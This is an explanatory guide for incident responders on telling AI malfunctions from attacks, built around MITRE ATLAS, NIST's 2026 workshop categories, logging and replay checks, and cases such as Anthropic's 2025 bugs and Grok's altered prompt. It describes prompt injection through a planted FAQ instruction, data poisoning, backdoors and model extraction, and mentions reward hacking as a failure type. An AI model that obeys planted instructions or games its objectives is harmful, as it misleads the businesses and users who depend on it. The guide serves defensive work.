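# Malfunction or attack: classifying anomalous AI behaviour with MITRE ATLAS

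## What counts as a malfunction, what counts as an attack, and what ATLAS describes

An AI system can behave abnormally because something in it has broken or because someone has interfered with it. Incident responders, the engineers and security staff who deal with such events, have to work out which happened, usually with incomplete records and while customers are still using the system. They need to know because malfunctions and attacks require different repairs, and different people need to be told. To investigate a possible attack, responders can consult MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of the goals and methods of adversaries who attack AI systems, which has no entries for accidents. MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, has maintained the catalogue since 2020.

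Suppose a shop charges for returns, but its support chatbot starts telling every customer that returns are free. An employee may have published next month's promotion too early in the help pages the chatbot looks up when answering. A software update may have dropped the returns policy from the chatbot's standing instructions, so the chatbot guesses. Or an outsider may have added a false sentence to a help page, or taken over an employee's account and rewritten the instructions. Customers get the same wrong reply in all four cases, and that reply is the first evidence the responder has.

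The free-returns reply is an *anomaly*, behaviour that departs from the system's recorded normal behaviour and that nobody can yet explain. It is a *malfunction* if no adversary caused it. Malfunctions can come from software bugs, bad data, flaws left by training, or drift, which is a change over time in the model's inputs or in what the right answer is.

An *attack* is a deliberate act by an adversary that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien et al., 2019) defines these properties in terms of authorised parties. Confidentiality means only they can access the data, the algorithm and the model; integrity means only they can modify the system; and availability means they can access it. The outsider's false sentence is an attack on integrity.

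*Misuse* is harm that someone does with a working, uncompromised system, such as when a fraudster has the chatbot draft scam letters. The *verdict* is the responders' recorded classification of the anomaly, with a stated confidence.

### Intent, or what was compromised

Siva Kumar and colleagues, writing for Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorted failures by intent. They listed eleven intentional failures, in which an active adversary subverts the system to reach a goal. These include poisoning the training data, stealing a model through careful queries, and planting backdoors that make a model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears. They also listed six unintentional failures, including reward hacking (a system scores well on its stated goal by means its designers did not want) and distributional shift (a system faces conditions unlike those of its tests). They defined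 an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This is narrower than a malfunction because it excludes faults such as a crashed data feed, which produces nothing formally correct and which responders see much more often than reward hacking.

Some of the seventeen entries closely resemble each other. An attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image can make a model classify a normal scan as abnormal, which is an intentional failure. Noise, fog and changed brightness also degrade image recognition when no attacker is involved, and that failure is unintentional. A responder who has only a noisy image and a wrong answer may be unable to tell which occurred.

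For each of the eleven attacks, Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked whether the attacker violates the traditional notion of access or authorisation. For seven they answered no, because the attacker sends queries that any user may send or contributes data through a channel open to everyone. A security team that finds no break-in in its logs has therefore ruled out only the other four attacks, and cannot yet conclude that the system malfunctioned.

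By 2020, responders' checklists made the same distinction, with a step for categorising an incident as an AI failure or an AI attack. Failures include data drift, feedback loops and mismatched software interfaces, while attacks include data poisoning, denial of service and model backdoors. Silenced monitoring alerts can also be listed as failures, which is odd because either a careless engineer or an intruder who wants to work undisturbed could silence an alert.

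The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since divided incidents differently. The White House's AI Action Plan tasked it with bringing AI into the standards and frameworks for incident response, and it held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. There Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed separating incidents in which the AI system is the object from those in which it is the subject.

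| Proposed category | Examples that NIST gave |
| --- | --- |
| AI under attack | Adversarial inputs such as prompt injection (text that makes a language model follow an adversary's instructions); model theft; data poisoning; model inversion and membership inference (recovering training data, or finding out whether a record was in it); supply-chain compromise of models, datasets, hardware or firmware; compromise of the infrastructure that runs the AI |
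| Misuse or malfunction: misuse | Help for a criminal who wants to make a bioweapon; a state actor who runs cyber operations through several accounts; distillation (training a new model on another's outputs) to obtain an uncensored version |
| Misuse or malfunction: malfunction | Hallucinations; reward hacking and specification gaming; sycophancy that encourages delusions or self-harm; operational failures in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure |

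The state actor in the middle row is as hostile as anyone in the top row, but he is grouped with the hallucinations because he used a working model and compromised nothing. NIST separates systems whose security properties someone has compromised from systems that did harm in some other way, whereas Siva Kumar and colleagues asked whether there was an adversary at all. Under NIST's definition, a responder who finds a malicious person in the logs must still establish that someone compromised the system's security before classifying the incident as an attack.

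The working definitions also set different thresholds. An attack counts as an incident when it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" confidentiality, integrity or availability, wording that NIST took from an existing government playbook. Misuse and malfunction count only when they have caused harm. If an employee catches the free-returns reply before any customer relies on it, it would still be an incident if a planted sentence caused it, but probably not if the cause was a stale promotion page.

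The arrangement is practical because Raunak and Cihon planned two workstreams, one to update existing cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and one to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Nelson (2026) took up the cybersecurity side at the same workshop, in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. He separated incidents in which AI is the victim or target, which fit the working definition, from those in which AI is a deceiver, such as by making an attacker's phishing messages more convincing.

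None of this is guidance yet, but NIST says the workshop's outcomes will inform future guidelines. A web search in October 2026 found nothing later from NIST on the two categories. The closest publication, *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), came out in August and covers a different project, a profile that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI.

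### Why two labels are too few

An attack can begin with a malfunction. Language models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. MITRE's case study AML.CS0022 describes how an attacker can exploit this by publishing a malicious package under the invented name and waiting for the model to recommend it to another programmer. This incident is *mixed*, because no adversary caused the hallucination but the malicious package is an attack. Recording only one of the two leaves either the package online or a model that will invent more package names.

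People can agree that an attack happened and still disagree about whether the software was defective. Ray, an open-source framework for running AI workloads on many machines, executes jobs without authenticating the sender. Researchers at the security firm Oligo found that intruders had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, replied that the missing authentication is a design decision and that users should run the software only in a safe network. According to MITRE, the dispute kept the vulnerability from showing up in ordinary static scans.

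The effect of an attack can also look exactly like a malfunction, and the word "malfunction" adds to the confusion because it can name either an effect or a cause. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a survey by Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists "Model Malfunction" as a possible impact of six of its twelve attack types, including data poisoning, prompt injection and the poisoning of documents that a model consults. That usage is reasonable in a list of effects, but in a verdict, "malfunction" names a cause. A responder who reads "the model malfunctioned" in a colleague's notes needs to find out which sense the colleague meant.

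Some anomalies stay *undetermined*. The shop may keep its chatbot's replies for only a week and keep no edit history for its help pages, so nobody can later tell who wrote the false sentence. The logs may also record an attack unrelated to the anomaly, such as a user's failed attempt to override the chatbot's instructions on the same morning that an employee published the wrong page.

Even attack and misuse can overlap. NIST classed distilling a model into an uncensored one as misuse, and model theft as an attack. In MITRE's technique Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002), the adversary collects a model's answers through repeated queries and trains a separate model to imitate it. The same person sending the same queries could fall into either NIST category, depending on what they do with the copy. A verdict should therefore describe what happened in a sentence or two as well as giving the label.

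### What ATLAS contains

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft released with MITRE and other organisations in October 2020. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The matrix was meant for security analysts, and its makers copied the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework.

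The catalogue is also a data file that anyone can read or load into software. Release 2026.07, the latest found in a web search in October 2026, has sixteen *tactics*. A tactic is the adversary's goal at one stage of an attack.

| Tactic | Identifier | What the adversary is trying to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | AML.TA0002 | Learn about the AI system in order to plan |
| Resource Development | AML.TA0003 | Make, buy or steal what the operation needs |
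| Initial Access | AML.TA0004 | Get into the AI system |
| AI Model Access | AML.TA0000 | Reach the model itself, directly or through a product |
| Execution | AML.TA0005 | Run malicious code hidden in AI files or software |
| Persistence | AML.TA0006 | Keep a foothold through restarts and password changes |
| Privilege Escalation | AML.TA0012 | Obtain higher permissions |
| Defense Evasion | AML.TA0007 | Escape AI-enabled security software |
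| Credential Access | AML.TA0013 | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | AML.TA0008 | Explore the AI environment from inside |
| Lateral Movement | AML.TA0015 | Move on to other systems in that environment |
| Collection | AML.TA0009 | Gather models, data and related information |
| AI Attack Staging | AML.TA0001 | Prepare and tailor the attack on the target model |
| Command and Control | AML.TA0014 | Send orders to compromised AI systems |
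| Exfiltration | AML.TA0010 | Carry off models, data or other information |
| Impact | AML.TA0011 | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and data, or people's confidence in them |

Fourteen of the sixteen ATLAS tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. Only AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are specific to AI, so an adversary attacking an AI system has mostly the same goals as one attacking any other computer system.

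*Techniques*, the level below tactics, are the methods an adversary uses to pursue a goal. ATLAS lists about a hundred techniques and nearly eighty sub-techniques, each with an identifier. For example, AML.T0051 is LLM Prompt Injection, and its sub-techniques cover injection by the user (AML.T0051.000), injection through a document or web page that the model reads (AML.T0051.001) and injection that stays dormant until an event triggers it (AML.T0051.002). A technique can serve several tactics. An adversary who makes an AI agent use its tools (AML.T0053) may be pursuing Execution, Privilege Escalation or Lateral Movement.

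The *platform* field lists the kinds of system a technique applies to, which can be predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI (models that act through tools) or enterprise (ordinary business computing). Prompt injection is labelled only generative and agentic, so a team with a fraud-scoring model that contains no language model can skip that entry. Training-data poisoning (AML.T0020), however, applies to all three kinds of AI.

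The *maturity* field is easier to misread. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced it in September 2025 as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting; "demonstrated" and "realized" mean stronger evidence, up to use by real adversaries. Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034), which runs up a victim's bill, is feasible. Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) is demonstrated, and training-data poisoning is realized. A "realized" grade means somebody has used the technique somewhere, which is little evidence of how often it happens and no evidence that it happened to the shop's chatbot.

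*Case studies* tie the techniques to events, and MITRE breaks each one into steps. In AML.CS0000, researchers attacked a model that detects malware's network traffic. They found a paper describing such a model, obtained about 60 million harmless and malicious traffic records, and trained a stand-in model. Then they removed fields from the malicious records and adjusted them against the model until it classified them as harmless with more than 80% confidence. The last step belongs to Defense Evasion, which is eighth in the matrix, but the preparation before it belongs to AI Attack Staging, which is thirteenth, so a responder should not expect an attack to follow the order of the table above.

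ATLAS also labels every case study an "incident" or an "exercise". The abuse of Ray clusters is an incident. EchoLeak (AML.CS0059) is an exercise. Researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak company data, and MITRE records no evidence that anyone exploited this in the wild. The ten most recently numbered case studies, AML.CS0058 to AML.CS0067, are all exercises. ATLAS is therefore a good guide to possible attacks but a poor basis for estimating how often they happen.

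ATLAS changes quickly. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and MITRE added Lateral Movement the following month. A technique number in an old incident file is hard to interpret unless the file also gives the ATLAS release.

ATLAS has no entries for accidental failures, such as a stale help page or a bad update. MITRE describes every tactic as something an adversary is doing, and it words the techniques the same way. But some of these techniques have effects that often occur by accident too. In Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031), an adversary uses hostile inputs to degrade a model's performance over time, and the performance curve may look just like drift. In Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002), an adversary traps an AI agent in an endless loop of tasks, which a programming mistake can also do. A responder who searches ATLAS for a symptom will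 nearly always find a matching attack, because ATLAS lists only attacks. The match is a hypothesis to test against accidental causes, which the responder has to identify without ATLAS.

Matching an incident to an ATLAS technique also doesn't show whether it was an attack on an AI system or misuse of one. ATLAS includes deepfake-assisted phishing (AML.T0052.001), in which the adversary uses AI to attack people and need not compromise any AI system. Its entry for direct prompt injection covers both users who want to take over a system and users who only want it to produce harmful text.

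The response depends on whether the incident is a malfunction, an attack or misuse. If the free-returns reply is a malfunction, the shop can restore the last good version, correct the page and decide what it owes the customers who relied on the answer. If it is an attack, restoring the page does not contain it, because whoever changed the page may still have access to the account they used. The shop has to revoke that access, find out how the attacker got in and check what else they touched. The model itself may also need repair, because MITRE warns that behaviour an adversary has trained into a model may persist after the poisoned data is removed. An attack may lead to a police investigation or a court case, so somebody must be able to show who has handled the logs and files since the event. More people also have to be informed, in some cases including the authorities. *Information Sharing,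 Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the May workshop, defined incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body or authority. Misuse calls for action against the user and perhaps tighter safeguards, but there is no compromised system to repair. Responders have to make most of these choices before they know which kind of incident it is. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, with instructions for the custody of affected systems and data.

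## Securing the evidence and running the first checks

The four possible causes of the shop's free-returns reply leave traces in different places. If an employee published a promotion too early, the help page's edit history has an entry under that employee's name. If an update dropped the returns policy, today's *system prompt* (the chatbot's standing instructions) differs from last week's. An outsider who edited a page or took over an account may have left a login from an unfamiliar address. A responder can compare these traces only if the shop was already recording them, and a hasty repair can erase them in minutes.

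### Which records to keep

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS Open, lists twelve fields that an AI system should log: the time, the identity of the user or machine, the prompt, the output, the model's name and version, the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), the response time, the documents retrieved, the tools called, the model's confidence, measures of drift, and an identifier that links the entries from one session.

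A team that logs only these fields will know the system's inputs and outputs, but little about changes to the system itself. The Coalition for Secure AI puts system-prompt and configuration versions in a separate list of baseline telemetry, and deployments and updates in another. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, also wants a record of every change to permissions and plugins, and of whether a person approved each tool call.

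| Record | What it helps to separate | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and raw outputs | A reply that one user's text provoked from a reply that everyone gets | Why everyone gets it |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions | A false help page from a model that ignored a correct one | Who wrote the false sentence, and why |
| Tool calls, with parameters and results | A bad decision by the model from a bad result returned by a tool | What text led the model to make the call |
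| Model and system-prompt versions, with hashes | A change in the system from a change in its inputs | Whether the recorded version was sound |
| Data provenance | Data from a controlled source from data that outsiders could add to | Whether an outsider meant harm |
| Load: requests, tokens and response time per account | A general rush of users from a few very busy accounts | Whether the busy accounts are hostile |
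| Change log and login records | A reviewed change from one that nobody approved | Whether the person named was the one at the keyboard |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, so changing even one word of the system prompt changes its hash. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the team recorded the hash, but a model that an attacker poisoned before then will also match. A shop that rents its model from a provider can't hash the *weights*, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. It can log the version name that the provider returns, but it has to ask the provider about anything the name doesn't show.

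The record should include raw outputs because a language model generally won't produce the same text twice. It should also include data provenance, which is easy to neglect, particularly when customers' messages later become training data. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tracking which user inputs entered which training set, since otherwise nobody can connect a strange answer in October with a message from March.

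The coalition wrote its list for security teams, and its explanations lean towards attacks. It attributes a sudden change in response time to resource-exhaustion attacks, misuse or hostile workloads, and doesn't mention ordinary heavy traffic. A responder can use the measurement but has to consider innocent explanations as well.

To judge a new figure in any of these records, a responder needs a *baseline*, a record of normal behaviour to compare it with. An average alone is not enough. Suppose the shop averages 40 complaints a day about its chatbot, and the daily count normally ranges from 25 to 55. The responder can conclude almost nothing from a total of 50, but 50 complaints that all mention returns would be striking if the usual number is two.

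Speakers at the May workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the US standards institute, doubted that many organisations have such records. In the abstracts NIST published, James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged". Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security company, argued that forensic work on AI agents fails unless the team has captured a "reproducibility envelope" beforehand, presumably meaning the inputs and settings needed to run the system again as it was.

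### Being able to see and being able to intervene

Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), rates an organisation's readiness on two axes, which combine to give four positions. *Observability* is how well staff can follow the system's internal state, data flows and grounds for a decision. *Controllability* is how far they can limit the effects of its behaviour.

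| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff can observe the system | The ideal: quick containment and recovery | Limited control: they recognise the anomaly but can't intervene |
| Staff cannot observe the system | Limited observation: they can't find the cause, so they shut down too much | Unmanaged: the most dangerous position |

The institute illustrates the unmanaged situation with an invented case similar to the shop's. At 2 p.m. a call-centre chatbot begins telling customers that returns are free, and the warehouse is soon in chaos. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the FAQ database the chatbot uses. The investigators look for an overridden command but find no trace. The model's developer says the model is working normally, and the company that adapted it for call centres finds nothing unusual in its training logs.

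Both companies could be telling the truth, since the instruction was in the database and neither had looked there. Finding no trace of an attack is evidence against one only if the logs cover the place where it would have left a trace. These logs did not cover the database, so the failed search was no reason to suspect a malfunction.

In the version of the institute's scenario that ends well, monitoring detects the edit to the database and the chatbot switches to a backup copy, both of which are ordinary engineering. The institute also describes, as a future design, an AI "incident judge" that works out the cause and chooses the containment. Such a tool would itself need protection, because an AI system that reads the logs will also read any instructions an attacker planted in them. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and suggests running them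 in isolation.

### Privacy rules and the forensic record

Good privacy practice removes much of the evidence a responder needs. Microsoft points out that AI systems often have minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs by default, which makes it harder to reconstruct the replies a user received, the data behind them or an attacker's methods. The company advises organisations to settle this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a shorter guide to the same practices, calls for compromise on both sides but leaves each organisation to decide the balance.

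If full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping either a hash of each prompt with the time, user and model, or the text with personal details masked. Masked text is much more useful for telling an attack from a malfunction because it remains readable and mostly replayable, although masking can remove an instruction that someone typed into a name or address field. With hashes, a responder who already has a suspicious prompt can find every account that sent exactly that prompt, but an attacker can change the hash by adding a full stop. Nobody can read an unknown prompt from its hash, search it for an injected instruction or replay it.

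A company can sensibly keep some records longer than others. Version numbers, file hashes, document identifiers and the change log usually contain little about customers, so keeping them for a long time carries little risk. Full prompts and outputs need restricted access and a shorter retention period, with a rule that any alert suspends automatic deletion. That period must still be longer than the company usually takes to notice a problem. If a shop deletes its replies after a week and customers take ten days to complain, the first faulty replies will already be gone.

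### Containing the anomaly without losing the evidence

Microsoft tells responders to contain first and investigate in parallel. Its guide calls for at least one containment action that a team can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause. The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to take forensic copies before containment. The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because many containment actions, such as switching a feature off, erase nothing. Resetting an agent's memory does erase data, which may include text that an attacker planted.

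The coalition's own table makes this mistake easy. Its containment steps for particular kinds of system include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history for models with memory. The steps for copying the vector database and the model weights come further down. (A *vector database*, or vector store, holds documents as lists of numbers so that a system can find passages by meaning.) A hurried responder who follows the table from the top could destroy evidence before reaching the step to preserve it.

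For the shop, a safe order would be as follows.

1. Stop the harm with a step that staff can undo. The chatbot can pass every question about returns to a person, or the shop can hide the suspect help page from the chatbot without deleting it. If an account looks compromised, staff should also suspend its access. They switch off automatic deletion of logs at the same time.
2. Copy what will disappear soonest. That usually means the memory of running sessions, then the logs, the help pages with their edit history, the vector database and the system prompt. If the shop runs its own model, it copies the weights too. Whoever makes each copy hashes it and writes down the time and their name.
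3. Only then reset, purge, retrain or roll back, making one change at a time and noting when.

The shop needs to copy the vector database separately, even if it has saved every help page. The database may still contain the old text after an employee corrects a page, so the chatbot can keep repeating a sentence that is no longer on the website. Rebuilding the database fixes the reply but also deletes the old text needed as evidence.

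It helps to make changes one at a time. If staff clear the memory, restore the old system prompt and remove the help page in the same five minutes, the wrong replies will probably stop, but nobody will know which step stopped them.

Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends containing an anomaly by isolating the smallest possible unit, such as one reference document, one outside service or one of an agent's tools. This keeps the rest of the business running and preserves more of the original conditions for testing than a complete shutdown would. How small that unit can be depends on how the system was built.

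### The first checks

Once the copies are safe, the responder tries to find the component producing the fault. It makes sense to start with ordinary engineering causes, because *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the primary cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. They are better at locating a fault than at showing whether somebody intended it.

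**Comparing the onset with the change log** takes minutes. The responder finds the first faulty output in the logs, since the first complaint may have come days later, and then checks what changed just before that output. If the first free-returns reply came at 14:03 and an employee published a page about free returns at 14:00, the page is an obvious possible cause.

In a system that changes often, a change can easily precede an anomaly by coincidence. If a team makes three changes a day at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the twelve hours before any given moment is about 78%, so finding one is weak evidence that it caused the anomaly. The chance for the preceding hour is about 12%, so a match that close deserves more attention. An empty log doesn't rule out a change, because it may have happened where nobody was logging, such as at the model's provider or in a document.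 An entry under an employee's name may be the work of someone who stole the password.

**Replaying the inputs** means sending the recorded prompts to the preserved copy, with the same documents, system prompt and settings. For an agent, the responder replaces real tools with stand-ins so that the test doesn't trigger real actions, such as shipping another order. If the fault comes back, its cause is probably somewhere in the copied material. This narrows the search but doesn't show whether anyone intended the fault, because a false sentence added by an outsider and a premature one added by an employee will produce the same reply.

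A clean replay is much weaker evidence than it would be for conventional software. Models usually choose among likely words partly at random, and removing that randomness does not make the service repeatable. Suiche reports that researchers at Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent 1,000 identical requests to a large open model and received 80 different outputs, which agreed for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. According to the company's explanation, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison, this happens mainly because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load. Batch size slightly affects how the computer rounds its arithmetic, and a tiny difference can change one word and so alter everything after it.

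The responder **looks for clusters** by checking whether the faulty outputs share a user, document, region or server. Faults confined to one user suggest a cause in that user's prompts, account or saved memory. If every wrong reply drew on the same help page, the page needs inspection. Faults confined to one server or region suggest a hardware problem or a partial update. The responder has to compare the faults with total traffic, because if 60% of all replies go to Europe, it is unremarkable for 60% of the wrong ones to go there. Testing dozens of groupings will turn up a few clusters by chance, so a cluster found this way needs confirmation on fresh data.

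An attacker's target can coincide with a technical boundary, so knowing which customers are affected may not be enough to tell an attack from a malfunction. For example, an attack on one customer and a corrupt profile belonging to that customer can both cause anomalies for that customer alone.

**Swapping one component at a time** for a known-good version is the most informative check and usually the slowest. Anthropic used it in spring 2026 after programmers complained that its coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. In one evaluation, an instruction to keep answers short accounted for a 3% drop, which weeks of earlier testing with a narrower set of evaluations had not revealed.

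The company added that the instruction caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes. When components interact like this, restoring any one of them may fix the fault, so the responder may blame whichever was restored first. The "known-good" version can also be flawed. If an attacker altered the training data in May, a model backup from June will carry the same flaw, and swapping it in will seem to rule out the model as the cause.

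### How many replays are enough

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that one replay looks clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* replays all look clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the responder needs that second figure to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

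rounded up to the next whole number. For a fault in 2% of runs, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0202, or 148.3, so 149 replays.

| Share of runs with the fault | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 16% | 18 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.8% | 373 |
| 0.18% | 1,663 |

For rare faults, 3 divided by *p* is a good approximation and easy to work out in one's head. A short test can easily miss such faults. An engineer who replays a conversation 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing a fault that occurs in 2% of runs. Twenty clean runs are good evidence only against faults that appear in more than about 14% of runs.

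Swapping components one at a time multiplies the number of runs needed. If the fault normally appears in 2% of runs, the responder needs 149 clean runs after each swap to bring the probability of seeing no fault by luck below 5%. For five components, that is 745 runs. Even then, if none of the five causes the fault, there is more than a one-in-five chance that at least one swap will seem to have fixed it. To guard against this, the responder can repeat the apparently successful swap, then put the suspect component back to see whether the fault returns.

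The formula holds only if the test reproduces the conditions in which the fault occurs. One fault that Anthropic found in 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when the user came back, but it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repetitive. In a fresh session *p* was zero, so no number of replays would have revealed the fault. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed the model's reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those in which staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

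Saved records can help when replay fails. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's published audit of 6,852 session files from the same coding tool, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but she didn't need to reproduce the bug, only to have logs from before and after the change. She could not have learned from such logs why the behaviour had changed.

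### Three overlapping faults in Claude, August and September 2025

All four checks were hard to apply in an earlier Anthropic case. In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and did not investigate until late August, as they increased. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku in the table are Claude models of different sizes.

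| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error: some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Fix deployed on 4 September, reaching all Anthropic's own servers by 16 September |
| Output corruption: a misconfiguration made very unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | Some Opus 4 and 4.1 requests until 28 August, and some Sonnet 4 requests until 2 September; no percentage given | Rolled back on 2 September |
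| Compiler bug: the likeliest next token sometimes disappeared from consideration | 25 or 26 August (the post-mortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests; no percentage given | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

The malfunction could have looked like an attack from outside. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, while others saw nothing wrong. A security analyst could have found a fair description of the model's worsening answers in ATLAS under Erode AI Model Integrity.

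The change log recorded the cause of the fault, but the timing of the complaints suggested a later change. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests over its servers. Staff did not immediately connect the two. The change had worsened a 24-day-old routing error by sending more requests to the wrong servers, so undoing it would probably have reduced the complaints without fixing the error.

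Reproducing the routing fault by replaying requests would have been laborious. If 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, a tester needs 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching one. These requests would not have been independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a conversation tended to stay on the server where it began. A tester who started on a healthy server could have sent hundreds of follow-up messages without meeting the fault. Even reaching a wrong server might not have revealed it, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which is one reason Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline. The compiler bug was even harder to reproduce, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

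Sticky routing also distorted the clusters. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and some of them got bad answers repeatedly. To a responder this would look like a fault in particular accounts, or even an attack on particular customers. Comparing platforms was more useful. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the output corruption affected neither. That pattern suggests the fault was in Anthropic's own servers rather than the model's weights, because faulty weights should have caused trouble on every platform.

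The compiler bug shows how swapping components can mislead. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround because its software occasionally dropped the likeliest next token. Engineers later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that ran at different numerical precision and so could produce different likeliest tokens. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to correct this and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug, which sometimes made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. Restoring the old code made the symptom go away. Anyone who stopped there would have blamed the August rewrite, although the compiler bug predated it.

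Anthropic gives further reasons for the slow diagnosis. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which together looked like random decline, and the company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls also prevented engineers from freely reading conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they lacked examples for reproducing the faults. Microsoft describes the same conflict between privacy and investigation. Anthropic promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy, along with continuous quality tests on the live system.

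Anthropic also revised its diagnosis publicly. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's entry in the company's status log, reported two resolved bugs on 9 September. Three days later, the company said that one of them had also affected Opus 3, and the post-mortem then listed three bugs. A diagnosis written on 9 September would have identified the right kind of cause but missed one of the bugs.

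The evidence that this was a malfunction comes from Anthropic's own account, but for each fault the account gives a dated change by the company's engineers, a mechanism that explains the symptom, and a correction. That is about as much as a responder can hope for. The evidence is weakest for the compiler bug on Sonnet 4. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on that model and rolled back the code as a precaution, so a careful responder would state lower confidence there.

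### The unauthorised change to Grok, May 2025

Four months earlier, a much stranger anomaly had a simpler explanation. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. According to the statement that VentureBeat reproduced, someone changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing xAI's review process for prompt changes. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributed it to an xAI employee.

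An outsider could partly diagnose the incident without any logs. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about South Africa. She told the news agency that someone had evidently hard-coded the response, because chatbot outputs normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points whatever the question. This was a good inference about where the response came from, because content that stays the same across unrelated users and questions probably comes from something they all share, and the system prompt is the obvious candidate.

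Her observation could not show whether anyone had permission to make the change. The investor Paul Graham thought the episode looked like a bug from a recent patch, also a reasonable reading of the public evidence. xAI still needed to know when the prompt had changed and whether the change had passed review. The company gave the time almost to the minute, so it presumably had some record of prompt changes. It did not describe that record or name the employee.

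Grok posted that a "rogue employee" was responsible. Responders should not treat such statements as evidence, because a chatbot generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. Unless it has access to the change log, it may be repeating what people are posting about it.

In July 2025 Grok produced offensive replies again, and this time xAI reported an accident. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July restored outdated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Staff then tested the instructions by removing parts of them, much as Anthropic did the following spring. The passage Willison (2025) quotes identifies three groups of lines as responsible, including one telling the bot not to fear offending politically correct people.

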